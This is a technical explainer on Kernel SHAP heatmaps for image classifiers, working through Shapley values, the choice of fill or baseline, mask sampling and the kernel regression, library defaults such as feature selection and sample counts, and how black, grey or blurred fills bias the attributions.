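# Kernel SHAP for images: how the fill, the number of masks and the threshold change the heatmap

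## What a Shapley-value heatmap measures

Kernel SHAP explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for models of any type, and their tests included a network that reads handwritten digits. On an image, the method hides random parts by filling them with something else, runs the model on each altered copy and fits scores to the outputs. These scores are estimates of Shapley values, a quantity from game theory. People usually view them as a heatmap drawn over the image, often with red where a pixel raised the output and blue where it lowered it. The heatmap is also called a saliency map or attribution map.

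The model here is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of one image and returns a number for each class, such as "dog" or "soup bowl". That number is usually a probability, but some users work with the logit, the raw score that the network's last step converts into a probability. Each heatmap concerns one class. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied Shapley values to single predictions years before SHAP. It usually explained the class that the model had predicted, but noted that any other class would do. A photograph that a model labels "wolf" therefore has one heatmap for "wolf" and another for "dog", and the same patch of snow may count for one class and against the other.

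People who look at a heatmap want to know how much each part of the image contributed to the classifier's output. To measure a part's contribution, the user must first specify what the image would be without it, because most classifiers need a value for every pixel and cannot run on an image with a part missing. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model is not a game in the game-theoretic sense, so the user has to define a game before computing Shapley values.

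### Players, masks and fills

A player is the unit that receives a score, either a single pixel or a region of pixels. A common type of region is the superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels. M is the number of players. A mask is an on/off pattern over the players. Players that are on keep their original pixels, and the fill replaces the pixels of the rest. The fill can be any pixel values, such as plain black, grey, a blurred copy of the image, or pixels from other photographs. Those other photographs form the background set.

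The value function v(S) ties these together. S is a set of players, and v(S) is the model's output for the chosen class when only the players in S are visible. With one fixed fill b, each value takes a single run of the model f on a composite image:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

Here x is the original image and S̄ is the set of players outside S. With a background set, the user pastes the visible players onto each background image in turn and averages the outputs. This is a marginal fill, which ignores the visible pixels, so a fish may end up surrounded by lawn. A conditional fill uses content that is plausible given the visible pixels, which for a fish is mostly water.

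The value v(S) is always the classifier's output for an edited photograph. The classifier may respond to the look of the edit, such as the hard edges of a black square, as well as to the loss of the original content. Missingness bias is a shift in the output caused by the look of the masked area rather than by the missing content.

### The Shapley value

The value function gives one number per mask, which is too many to look at. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a solution for cooperative games, reduces them to one number per player. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a group that forms at random. The players join the group one by one, and player i's value is the change in the group's total when i joins, averaged over all possible orders.

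One of Shapley's examples is a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who can work it. The landlord does not work and the peasants have no land, so neither side harvests anything alone. With one landlord and one peasant, whoever arrives second adds the whole crop. Each arrives second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the crop.

For an image, joining means becoming visible. Written out, with N for the set of all players and |S| for the number of players in S, the Shapley value is

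$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when player i is added to the players in S. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orders in which exactly those players come before i. Its numerator multiplies the |S|! ways to arrange the players before i by the (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players after it.

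This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible value function:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), the output for the intact image minus the output when the fill covers everything.
- Symmetry: two players that change the output equally, whichever others are visible, get equal scores.
- Dummy: a player that never changes the output gets zero.
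- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. When a user averages the outputs of two models, the scores average too.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of these is consistency, which means that a player's score must not fall if the model changes so that the player's effect grows or stays the same whichever other players are present.

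The axioms determine the formula for a given v, but not which v to use. Chen and colleagues point out that Shapley values satisfy the axioms under every fill, each time with respect to the game that fill defines. This matters most for the dummy axiom, which doesn't guarantee that a pixel the model ignores will score zero. With a conditional fill, such a pixel can have a nonzero score, because revealing it can change what is plausible elsewhere in the image, and so change v.

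### Three regions worked through

Suppose a photograph has three players: a dog's head (A), its body (B) and a patch of grass (C). The model assigns "dog" the following probabilities under the eight masks.

| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Three players can appear in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the output goes from 0.1 to 0.4, then to 0.9, then stays at 0.9, so A adds 0.3, B adds 0.5 and C adds nothing. The same calculation gives each player's contribution in the other five orders.

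| Order of appearance | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.017 |

The averages must sum to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because every row starts at 0.1, the output for the covered image, and ends at 0.9, the output for the intact one.

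Simpler methods give different numbers. Hiding one region at a time from the full image gives 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 1.0, which is more than the total to be divided among the regions. Revealing one region at a time gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which add up to less than that total. The head and the body contribute more together than they do separately. Hiding counts this joint effect twice, once for each of them, while revealing leaves it out.

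The opposite situation, where either of two parts is enough on its own, can be worse. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is masked, the result is still certain to be 1, so masking one at a time makes both values look irrelevant. With both masked, the chance of a 1 is 3/4. That leaves 1/4 to explain, and the Shapley calculation gives each value 1/8. An image with two dogs could cause the same problem.

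Štrumbelj and Kononenko also show that Shapley values split each interaction equally among the regions involved, which makes a score easier to trace. In the dog photograph, A alone adds 0.3 to the starting point and B alone adds 0.2. Together they add 0.8, so their interaction is 0.3. A and C have an interaction of 0.1, and B and C have none. These contributions total 0.9, but the full image is only 0.8 above the starting point, so the three-way interaction is −0.1. Each region's Shapley value is the amount it adds alone, plus half of each of its pairwise interactions and a third of the three-way interaction. For A that is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.033, or 0.467 again. The grass, C, gets half of 0.1 minus a third of 0.1, or 0.017. Its score is positive only because it helps a little when the body is missing, which is never the case in the actual photograph.

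The scores do not reliably predict the model's output for partly covered images. Adding A's score to 0.1, the output with everything covered, gives 0.567, but the model outputs 0.4 when only A is visible. Additive scores match the model exactly when everything is covered and when nothing is. For partly covered images they approximate the output, and Kernel SHAP fits them by weighted linear regression.

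The Shapley values also depend on whether they are computed from the probability or the logit. In a two-class model, the logit is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Using it in the dog example moves A's share of the total from 58 to 57 percent and B's from 40 to 42, a change too small to notice in a heatmap. The two scales can rank regions differently when the classifier is very confident, because a step from 0.98 to 0.999 is a tenth the size of a step from 0.4 to 0.6 in probability but nearly four times its size in log-odds.

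### The fill sets the zero point

Since the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), a heatmap explains the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the fill, which the user chose. In the example, the model gave the fill alone a score of 0.1 for "dog". If the fill had scored 0.5, the same photograph and model would have left only 0.4 to distribute. If it had scored 0.95, the total would have been negative, and the heatmap for a correct and confident "dog" would on balance have shown evidence against a dog, even with no error in the arithmetic.

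The fill can change the split between players as well as the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods of this family, gives the example of a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If a missing input is replaced by 0, the product is 0 unless both inputs are present, so each gets 1/2. If the first input's replacement is 1 and the second's stays 0, the total to explain is still 1, but removing the first input changes nothing, so the second gets all the credit. Each split is correct for its own replacement values. Sarpong and Commey make this comparison with Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the model's gradients, and the Shapley calculation gives the same results.

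A heatmap is therefore incomplete unless its fill is reported. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, warns that the choice of reference image has a big effect and says that people usually assume a "neutral" image. Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral image always exists.

### Why exact calculation fails for images

Three players require eight masks, and each additional player doubles the number. With 20 regions as players, the total is 1,048,576 masks. If the background set has 100 images, a single heatmap requires about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact calculation at roughly 20 players.

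A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If every pixel is a player, there are 2^784 masks, or about 10^236, which is too many for any computer to evaluate. Some models, such as decision trees, have a structure that makes exact Shapley values faster to compute. For an arbitrary model the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

So everyone uses a random sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a digit. The default in shap, the library most people use, is 2M + 2048 masks, according to *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026), an astronomy paper that kept the default. For the digit, that is only 3,616 masks. The heatmap is therefore an estimate of the Shapley values, and a second run with different random masks will give a somewhat different one.

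### What the user has to choose

Before the heatmap is computed, the user chooses a class, an output scale, the players, the fill (with its background set, if it has one), and the number and kind of masks. The user then chooses a threshold to separate highlighted pixels from the rest. Software makes many of these choices by default, so they are easy to miss, but they still affect the heatmap. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove parts of the input, which output they track and how they summarise the effects, and found that many well-known methods differ in only one of these respects.

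Researchers disagree most about the fill. Covert and colleagues hold that only the conditional fill is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues, who include all three members of that team, later defended two options: the marginal fill for finding out which inputs the model uses, and the conditional fill for finding out which inputs carry information. They advise against a single fixed fill, although plain grey or black remains common in image work. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists an objection to each option: fixed values can produce unrealistic inputs, marginal fills break the links between features, and conditional fills take more computation and can give credit to features with no influence on the output. Other researchers want the fill to use causal knowledge, but this requires a causal graph, which hardly anyone has. Researchers also dispute whether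 the Shapley value measures importance at all, whatever the fill. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the Shapley axioms do not by themselves make the scores a sound guide to which features to keep.

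## How Kernel SHAP turns random masks into pixel scores

Kernel SHAP does not reveal players one at a time in random orders. It runs the model on a sample of masks and looks for the M scores that best reproduce the outputs by simple addition. For a mask that shows the players in S, the additive prediction is

$$v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$$

where v(∅) is the output for the fill alone. No set of scores fits every mask unless the model itself is additive over the players, so the method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors. With the right weights and all the masks, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample of masks they approach those values as the sample grows.

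### One run from start to finish

1. Run the model on the intact image and on the fill alone. This gives v(all) and v(none), which every run needs.
2. Draw a mask. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe a two-step draw that avoids listing all 2^M masks. The software first picks the number of visible players, k, with probability proportional to 1/(k(M − k)). It then picks k players at random, with every set of that size equally likely.
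3. Build the filled images. With a background set of 100 images, one mask produces 100 composites.
4. Run the model on each composite and average the outputs for the chosen class. The average is v(S). If the user asks shap for log-odds, the library averages the probabilities first and converts afterwards.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of masks runs out, then solve the regression for the scores.

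Step 4 accounts for almost all the computation. A classifier returns an output for every class in one run, so the same composites can be used for both the "wolf" and "dog" heatmaps, and only the outputs used in the regression differ. Each output also helps determine the scores of all M players. Olsen and Jullum give this as the reason Kernel SHAP is more efficient than methods that sample orders of appearance, which use only some of the outputs for each player.

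The same mask can be drawn more than once, and each draw counts in the fit. When there are few players, some of this random sampling is unnecessary. According to *RelShap* (2026), a paper on a related explanation method, Kernel SHAP lists every mask of a given size whenever the budget permits, and samples only from the remaining sizes.

### The Shapley kernel

The weights come from a formula called the Shapley kernel. A mask with k visible players out of M gets the weight

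$$w(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of masks with k visible players. Multiplying the weight by that number gives (M − 1)/(k(M − k)), the total weight of all masks with k visible players, which determines the probabilities in step 2. Because masks are already drawn in proportion to their kernel weights, each drawn mask has equal weight in the regression, and applying the kernel again would incorrectly count those weights twice.

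With ten players, the draw works out as follows.

| Visible players | Number of masks | Chance of drawing this row | Chance of each single mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 39.3% | 1.96% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 22.1% | 0.25% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 16.8% | 0.07% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 14.7% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 252 | 7.1% | 0.03% |

A mask that shows one player is 70 times as likely as a mask that shows five. *Kernel SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, says this is because a player's effect is easiest to study when the player is alone or when everything else is present.

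The kernel also favors mask sizes that allow fewer comparisons between players, so that every size has the same total influence on those comparisons. A mask helps to compare two players only if it shows one and hides the other. In a 784-pixel digit, a mask that shows one pixel compares it with 783 hidden ones, while a mask that shows half the pixels makes 392 × 392, or 153,664, comparisons. That is about 196 times as many, so the kernel makes the one-pixel size about 196 times as likely as the half-and-half size. The Shapley value has the same balance because a player in a random order is equally likely to arrive in any position.

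For the digit, about 14 percent of the masks show or hide exactly one pixel, and about 41 percent show or hide ten or fewer. Only 15 percent show between a quarter and three-quarters of the pixels. If the software instead flipped a coin for each pixel, nearly every mask would show between 350 and 434 pixels.

As a result, more than a third of the masks hide at least 90 percent of the digit's pixels, so the classifier often receives an image that is mostly fill. Another third hide at most 10 percent, which leaves the image close to the original. The fill therefore affects much more than the starting value v(none).

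### Two masks become constraints

When k is 0 or M, the denominator of the kernel is zero and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the fit may not make any error on that mask. For the empty mask this fixes the starting point at v(none). For the full mask it forces the scores to add up to v(all) − v(none), which is the efficiency axiom. The regression is then

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<M} w(|S|)\Bigl[v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=\Delta$$

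where Δ = v(all) − v(none).

Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before solving. Other implementations replace the infinite weights with a large number. Olsen and Jullum use a million, and a teaching notebook in SHAP's documentation uses 10,000. On the dog photograph from the previous section, even 10,000 gives scores correct to four decimal places.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution for a sample of n masks. Let z be a mask written as a column of ones and zeros, with a one for each visible player. Define

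$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} z_m z_m^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n} z_m\bigl[v(z_m)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Entry (i, j) of Â is the fraction of masks that show both i and j. Entry i of b̂ is the average rise in output above the fill, counting a zero for each mask that hides i. With **1** for a column of ones, the scores are

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

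The product Â⁻¹b̂ is the solution without the constraint on the sum. The rest of the expression calculates how far the sum of that solution is from Δ and spreads the difference over the players. Â has M² entries, which is a manageable 614,656 for a digit but about 2.5 billion for a 224-by-224 photograph with one player per pixel.

### Why the answer is the Shapley value

If the sample contains every mask in its proper proportion, each player is visible half the time and every pair of players is visible together equally often. The solution then shrinks to

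$$\phi_i=\frac{\Delta}{M}+c\,(b_i-\bar b),\qquad c=2\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{M-1}\right)$$

where b̄ is the average of the b's. Each player starts with an equal share of the total, then moves up or down according to whether the output tends to be higher when that player is visible.

Subtracting the score of player j from the score of player i, and writing out the kernel, gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

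Each bracket compares showing i and hiding j with the reverse, while the same other players stay visible. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The regression scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences between players and the same total, so they are identical.

Lundberg and Lee reached this result by starting with LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear function to a model's outputs for masked inputs but chooses its weights by rule of thumb. They asked which weights would make LIME's scores satisfy the Shapley properties, and found the kernel above, used with a squared error and no penalty on the size of the scores. While preparing the paper, they discovered that econometricians had proposed an equivalent constrained problem in 1988. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes several later estimators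 that keep the regression but fit functions more complex than a linear one to the same kind of sample, then compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

### The three regions again

In the dog photograph, the scores for the head (A), the body (B) and the grass (C) must add up to 0.8. With three regions, the kernel gives the same weight, 1/3, to each of the six masks that show one or two of them.

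Suppose a run draws only the three masks that each show one region. Shown alone, the regions raise the output by 0.3, 0.2 and 0. These sum to 0.5, which is 0.3 short of the required total, so the regression adds 0.1 to each region's score.

If the run draws only the three masks that show two regions, it measures only the drop in score from hiding each region alone: 0.6, 0.4 and 0. These drops add up to 0.2 more than the required total, so the regression subtracts 0.067 from each.

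| Masks in the sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that show one region | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Three that show two regions | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| All six | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The last row holds the exact Shapley values. In this example, each one is the average of the two values above it. The short formula gives the same answer. The b's are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, their average is 0.183, and c is 3, so A's value is 0.267 + 3 × 0.067 = 0.467.

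The grass's score changes sign with the masks, so a heatmap would colour it red for the first sample and blue for the second. In these samples, showing the grass (C) alone or removing it from the full image did not change the model's output. Its whole score comes from the constraint, which divided a shortfall or surplus caused by the head and body equally among the head, body and grass.

The same thing can happen with pixels. If every mask in the sample shows a single pixel against the fill, and no pixel raises the output on its own, each pixel gets 1/784 of the total and the heatmap is flat. Real samples include masks that show different numbers of pixels, but this equal sharing can still leave faint colour over an unimportant area.

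A sample can also be too small to determine every score. Suppose a run draws just two masks, one that shows A and one that shows B and C. The best score for A is then 0.45. The scores for B and C must add up to the remaining 0.35, but any split fits the sample equally well, because each mask either shows both or hides both. Finding M scores with a fixed sum takes at least M − 1 masks that are different enough to separate the players, and a good estimate takes many more.

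### From a conditional expectation to one grey patch

The regression accepts whatever values v(S) the user supplies. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, the average output over images that agree with the visible pixels. They then simplify it twice to make it computable:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb E[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

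The first expression is the conditional fill and the second is the marginal fill. Replacing the first with the second assumes that the hidden pixels are independent of the visible ones, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent.

The third expression replaces the whole background set with its average image, so each mask needs only one run of the model. It also assumes that the model is linear, meaning the output for an average image equals the average of the outputs. Image classifiers are not linear. Suppose half the background images are black where the hidden patch lies and half are white, and the model outputs 0.3 for the photograph with either fill. The average fill is a grey patch, which appears in none of the background images, and the model might output 0.6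 for the photograph with that patch.

Lundberg and Lee call both assumptions optional, but most users make at least the first. Olsen and Jullum think most software uses the marginal version probably because it is demanding to model how features depend on one another for arbitrary sets of visible features. In shap, the user supplies a background set, and a set of one image acts as a single fixed fill. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation recommends a single reference or a k-means summary, which replaces many examples with a few cluster averages. A user who follows this advice moves from the second expression towards the third, perhaps without noticing.

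The proof that the regression recovers the Shapley values still holds, but these are the Shapley values of the simplified game. Using more masks cannot recover those of the game in the original definition.

### The tests in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on images using a convolutional network pretrained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, two dense layers and an output for each of the ten digits. They compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with two versions of DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a reference input. Kernel SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and Lundberg and Lee changed LIME to score single pixels for a fair comparison.

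"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" compared methods by using their pixel scores to turn an 8 into a 3. For each method, the test masked the 20 percent of pixels (about 157 of 784) that the scores ranked as best to remove, then measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits over 20 random images. The paper presents the results as support for methods that come closer to Shapley values.

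This early evidence comes from only twenty images of one kind of digit, so we can infer little from it about photographs. The test also favors Kernel SHAP, because it scores methods on how well they predict what masking does to the output, which is what Kernel SHAP is fitted to do. The inventors used about 64 masks per pixel on an image with fewer pixels than a desktop icon, which shows how much computation they thought a small image needed.

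Two other experiments asked people to divide credit. In the first, with 30 participants, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 otherwise. In the second, with 52 participants, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved, and their scores were 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the two symptoms, and 3, 2 and 0 for the men. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. These experiments test the definition of fair credit on small problems with known rules, where nothing has to be estimated from random masks.

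### What current software does by default

Few users choose 50,000 masks. SHAP's documentation gives 2M + 2048 as the automatic setting, where M is the number of regions or pixels, and so does Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for another implementation. The fixed 2,048 makes up most of the total when there are only a few regions, but very little of it when there are many pixels.

| Players | Masks by default | Masks per player |
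|---|---|---|
| 11 superpixels | 2,046 (all of them) | 186 |
| 50 superpixels | 2,148 | 43 |
| 784 pixels | 3,616 | 4.6 |
| 50,176 pixels (224 by 224) | 102,400 | 2.0 |

With up to 11 players, the default number of masks is enough to cover every mask, so there is no sampling noise. The digit has 1,568 possible masks that keep or hide exactly one pixel, but only about 500 of its 3,616 sampled masks (14 percent) are of this kind, so most of the 1,568 never appear. With 100 background images, the 3,616 masks take 361,600 model runs.

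Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, uses 25 samples by default, although comments in the same code list the default as 50. The first two samples are always the full image and the fill alone, each with a weight of a million, so only 23 are random. By default, Captum also fills with zeros and treats every number in the input as a separate player. A colour pixel therefore counts as three players, and a mask can remove its red value while leaving its green and blue.

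A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 such players. Twenty-three random masks are too few to determine that many scores, so infinitely many heatmaps fit the results equally well. The software returns one of these heatmaps, with no basis for preferring it to the others. Captum's documentation recommends grouping pixels into a small number of superpixels, but the default 25 samples are still too few to determine the scores of 50 superpixels. The *KernelShap* in PnPXAI, another toolkit, groups pixels into regions by default but keeps the 25 samples and the zero fill.

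These defaults may be reasonable for checking that the code runs, but they are a poor basis for a heatmap meant for interpretation. When a paper reports only "Kernel SHAP with default settings", the number of masks could be 25 or 100,000.

### The default that sets most pixels to zero

By default, shap can also select a subset of players and set all other scores to zero before it computes the final scores. This can change a heatmap more than the number of masks does. The library selects the players with the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the scores' absolute values and pushes small scores to exactly zero. It then fits the remaining players again without the penalty, a procedure known as a debiased lasso.

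Selection works well when most features don't affect the model's output. Lundberg and Lee used it when they compared Kernel SHAP with older estimators on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Across 200 repeated estimates at each sample size, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than the older estimators to reach the same accuracy, particularly with the penalty. An image classifier is less like the second tree, since it may draw a little evidence from each of thousands of pixels.

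Before version 0.47.0, shap's default setting was "auto", which applied a selection criterion called AIC if shap had evaluated less than 20 percent of the possible masks, and otherwise kept every player. The default is now "num_features(10)", which keeps only the top ten features. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 but leave this change out of that version's list. The same script can therefore produce a different heatmap after a routine update.

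On a digit with one player per pixel, at most 10 of the 784 scores can now differ from zero. These scores must still add up to v(all) − v(none), so they also include what the other pixels contributed. If 100 pixels each contributed 0.008 to a total of 0.8, the ten with nonzero scores would average 0.08, ten times the correct score, and the other ninety would appear to contribute nothing.

In the dog example, the scores change only slightly. Keeping two regions and fitting all six masks gives the head 0.475, the body 0.325 and the grass zero, compared with exact values of 0.467, 0.317 and 0.017. With 11 superpixels, one region would get a score of zero even though the library had evaluated every possible mask.

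The theorem that justifies Kernel SHAP has no penalty term, so anyone who wants estimates of all the Shapley values should turn feature selection off. According to Seldon's documentation, setting l1_reg to 0 or False does this. Otherwise, anyone repeating the 2017 digit test would have to choose 157 pixels to mask using at most ten non-zero scores for each class.

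## The case for one fixed fill: black, grey, average or blur

Every mask leaves holes, and the simplest way to fill them is to use one image for the whole run. Black is the traditional choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, named the black image as the reference for object recognition. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), a paper on Shapley values for images, still gives zeros and dataset means as its examples. SHAP's tutorial notebook *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* uses inpainting to extend the photograph's surrounding pixels into each hole, and offers blur as an alternative. The notebook uses a different Shapley estimator from Kernel SHAP, but it also makes only one filled image per mask.

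### Cost, repeatability and a clear question

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out in an audit of Shapley methods that a fixed fill needs one run of the model per mask. A background set of 100 images needs 100 runs per mask. With a fixed fill, the same total number of runs could cover 100 times as many masks, which would cut the sampling noise to about a tenth.

A fixed fill is also easy to reproduce. "Black" or "mid-grey" describes it almost completely, while repeating a run with 100 background photographs requires the same 100 photographs. The masks are random in both cases, but publishing the random seed lets others regenerate them.

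With a fixed fill, it is also easy to state the comparison that the scores explain, such as why the model output 0.9 for this photograph and 0.1 for a grey rectangle. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, value an explicit comparison because the user can fit it to the decision at hand. For a rejected loan applicant, who can finish school but can't get younger, they suggest a reference profile of the same age. Age then scores zero, and the scores go to things the applicant could change. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, mention a similar use in imaging, where a well-chosen reference restricts the explanation to changes over time.

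### Axioms for the model

Shapley values satisfy the usual axioms with every fill, so those axioms can't be used to choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms as conditions on the model instead of the value function, and whether they hold then depends on the fill. In one of their examples, the model is f = y², which ignores its other input, x. The case to explain, x = 5 and y = 5, is extremely rare. In all other cases x is 1, and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. With a conditional fill, revealing either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25. Each input therefore gets half of the 22.5 increase, although the model never uses x. With a fixed fill, x gets zero because changing it never changes the output.

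The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the model used only three. The conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while the fixed fill gave them zero.

They then prove that, for a given fill, the Shapley calculation is the only method that meets five conditions, along with some technical requirements. Linearity, dummy and symmetry are the familiar conditions, now applied to the model. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as storing brightness as 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, doesn't change the scores as long as the fill changes units too. Demand monotonicity means that if brightening a pixel never lowers the output, it never lowers that pixel's score either. Schut and colleagues later proved that the fixed-fill version satisfies eight such conditions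 for a broad class of neural networks. Integrated gradients satisfies the same eight, and Schut and colleagues leave open whether the uniqueness proof extends to that class.

The theorem takes the fill as given, so it can't show whether black is better than grey. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that users have the extra work of choosing a fill and remembering it when they read the scores, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. Their experiments use tabular data, and they concede that on images the method tends to produce unrealistic mixtures of black and original pixels.

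Users who set the fill to "zero" should also check whether it is applied before or after normalisation. Many networks expect inputs normalised so that zero is the average of the training data. Schut and colleagues point out that a zero is black before normalisation and the average colour after it. Captum's default zero fill can therefore be either colour, depending on where in the code the normalisation happens.

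### A pixel that matches the fill scores zero

The main objection to a fixed fill is easiest to see in a linear model, where the output is a constant plus each pixel's value times its weight. Revealing pixel i replaces the fill value b with the original value x, and the output changes by the same amount whatever else is visible. The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-b_i)$$

Take a weight of 0.4 and a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

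| Fill | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mid-grey | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| White | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The black pixel looks irrelevant with a black fill and counts against the class with a white one, although the model is the same. The zeros on the diagonal also hold for nonlinear models, because hiding a pixel that already has the colour of the fill leaves the image unchanged, which makes every difference in the Shapley formula zero. Only sampling noise can give such a pixel a nonzero score.

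The handwritten digits in MNIST are white strokes on black. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the empty space on its left, where an 8 has strokes. With a black fill, that space has a Shapley value of zero, however much the network relies on it. Superpixels reduce the problem, because a region's value is certain to be zero only if the whole region matches the fill.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that with a black reference, the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale in a photograph. They compare this to a medical model with blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but with a reference of zero it would get no importance. They also note that the inventors of integrated gradients knew that values matching the reference get no importance, and defended this as part of what a reference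 means, since a map shouldn't highlight features that are already missing.

### What blur, noise and opposite colours favour

Sturmfels and colleagues studied integrated gradients, not Kernel SHAP. Integrated gradients fades in the whole image from the reference and adds up the model's gradients along the way, while the Shapley calculation switches players on one at a time. The two methods give identical scores in a linear model but can differ in other models. For example, when a model cubes the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, and the fill is zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate scores of 180 and 36 for integrated gradients but 170 and 46 for the Shapley version. The effects of each fill described below should therefore have the same direction in Kernel SHAP, though perhaps not the same size.

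To avoid matching colours, the fill can set every colour value to its minimum or maximum, whichever is further from the original, which Sturmfels and colleagues call the maximum distance baseline. This fill is rather like a harsh negative and contains a lot of information about the photograph, so the map no longer compares the photograph with an absence of information. In a linear model, it also favours very dark and very bright pixels, which can be up to twice as far from their fill as mid-grey ones.

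Blur biases the heatmap towards edges and fine texture. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so blurring barely changes a patch of clear sky but changes whiskers or lettering a lot. Blur can also leave too much information in the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly name the contents of completely blurred photographs (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*). If the classifier can do that too, v(none) is already high, which leaves less of the score for the heatmap to explain.

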